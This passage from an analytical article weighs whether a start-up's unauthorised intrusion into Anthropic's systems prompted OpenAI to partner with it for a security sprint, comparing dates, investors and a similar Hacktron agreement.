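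OpenAI and Cathedral were probably already talking before 26 October, so the short gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Before a company lets outsiders attack its internal systems, it normally checks who they are and settles confidentiality, liability and the list of permitted targets. OpenAI would otherwise have had to do this in five working days and a weekend, with a firm that Anthropic had just accused of hiding part of its activity. This was possible if OpenAI left the details for later, since it said only that it was planning the sprint.

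If the talks began before the Post's article appeared, the article didn't start them, but the intrusion still could have. Cathedral had finished its work at Anthropic some time before the article, and officials had already seen the draft report, so OpenAI could have heard about the intrusion from one of them or from Cathedral itself. No outlet reports that it did, and Cathedral would have committed a much worse breach of confidence by describing Anthropic's flaws to its main rival than by warning the government. If the talks began in the summer, the intrusion didn't start them either, though it may have helped Cathedral close the deal.

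#### OpenAI's other security work

OpenAI would have run another sprint with or without Cathedral. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, which was online by September, describes an earlier sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's newest models to find and fix flaws across its systems. OpenAI was also already working with outside security firms. On 8 October TrustedSec, an established consultancy, announced that it had joined OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network and planned to use OpenAI's models in its work for clients. TrustedSec will use the models to test those clients' defences, whereas Cathedral will use them to test OpenAI's. The intrusion can therefore at most explain why OpenAI chose Cathedral for the sprint, not why it wanted outside help.

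OpenAI was announcing something about security every few days at the time. One of its models had helped find the PHP flaws, and the company had responded with a campaign to find and repair flaws in other popular software. Almost any event in the industry would therefore have fallen within a week of an OpenAI security announcement, which makes the seven-day gap less striking.

#### Shared investors

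The two companies appear to have investors in common. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, which led Cathedral's funding round, had both bought shares in OpenAI. No outlet reports that these investors had a part in the partnership, and venture firms of this size invest in hundreds of companies, most of which never work together. A board member could easily have introduced Kliger to OpenAI's security team, but OpenAI would still have needed some reason to think Cathedral was good at breaking into computer systems.

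#### The comparison with Hacktron

On 6 November, four days after the Cathedral announcement, OpenAI announced a separate agreement with Hacktron. According to EconoTimes, Hacktron will assess whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services. Cathedral had exploited a weakness of roughly this kind at Anthropic. If Cathedral's route through vendors' software impressed OpenAI, it is odd that OpenAI chose another firm to test such connections. OpenAI has not published the limits of the sprint, so Cathedral may be testing them too, but its announced task is much more general.

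Hacktron's agreement with OpenAI supports the idea that the intrusion helped Cathedral. Like Cathedral, Hacktron was best known for breaking into a leading AI developer, in its case OpenAI, by a route that began in another company's software. OpenAI announced agreements with these two small firms within one week, and both intrusions were recent. It seems to value people who have proved they can break into systems, even if they did so without permission.

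Hacktron also had to wait longer. Its researchers broke into OpenAI on 25 July, and Yildirim links to a Guardian report on the break-in dated 18 September. OpenAI announced the agreement about 15 weeks after the break-in and seven weeks after the report. If OpenAI usually moves at a similar pace, it did not go from reading about Cathedral to announcing a partnership in one week. This estimate relies on only one other case, but the legal work that such a project requires also suggests a longer timeline.

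#### Evidence and inference

There is no direct evidence that the intrusion influenced OpenAI's choice of Cathedral. Neither company has publicly explained the choice or said when they first spoke, and no outlet quotes anyone with knowledge of the talks. The link is an inference from the dates, Cathedral's task and the start-up's lack of any other public achievement, all of which are on record.

The intrusion probably helped Cathedral get the partnership. OpenAI was unlikely to invite a months-old company to attack its systems without some proof of ability, and the intrusion is the only proof that anyone outside Cathedral is known to have seen. OpenAI could instead have relied on a private demonstration or a recommendation from one of the federal agencies. The Post's article probably did not start the talks, but it may have affected when OpenAI announced the partnership, since Cathedral first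 became known to the public that week.

The date when OpenAI and Cathedral first made contact, or signed their first confidentiality agreement, would largely settle whether the intrusion prompted OpenAI's interest. If it came before Cathedral's first attempt to break into Anthropic's software, OpenAI was already interested in Cathedral before the intrusion.
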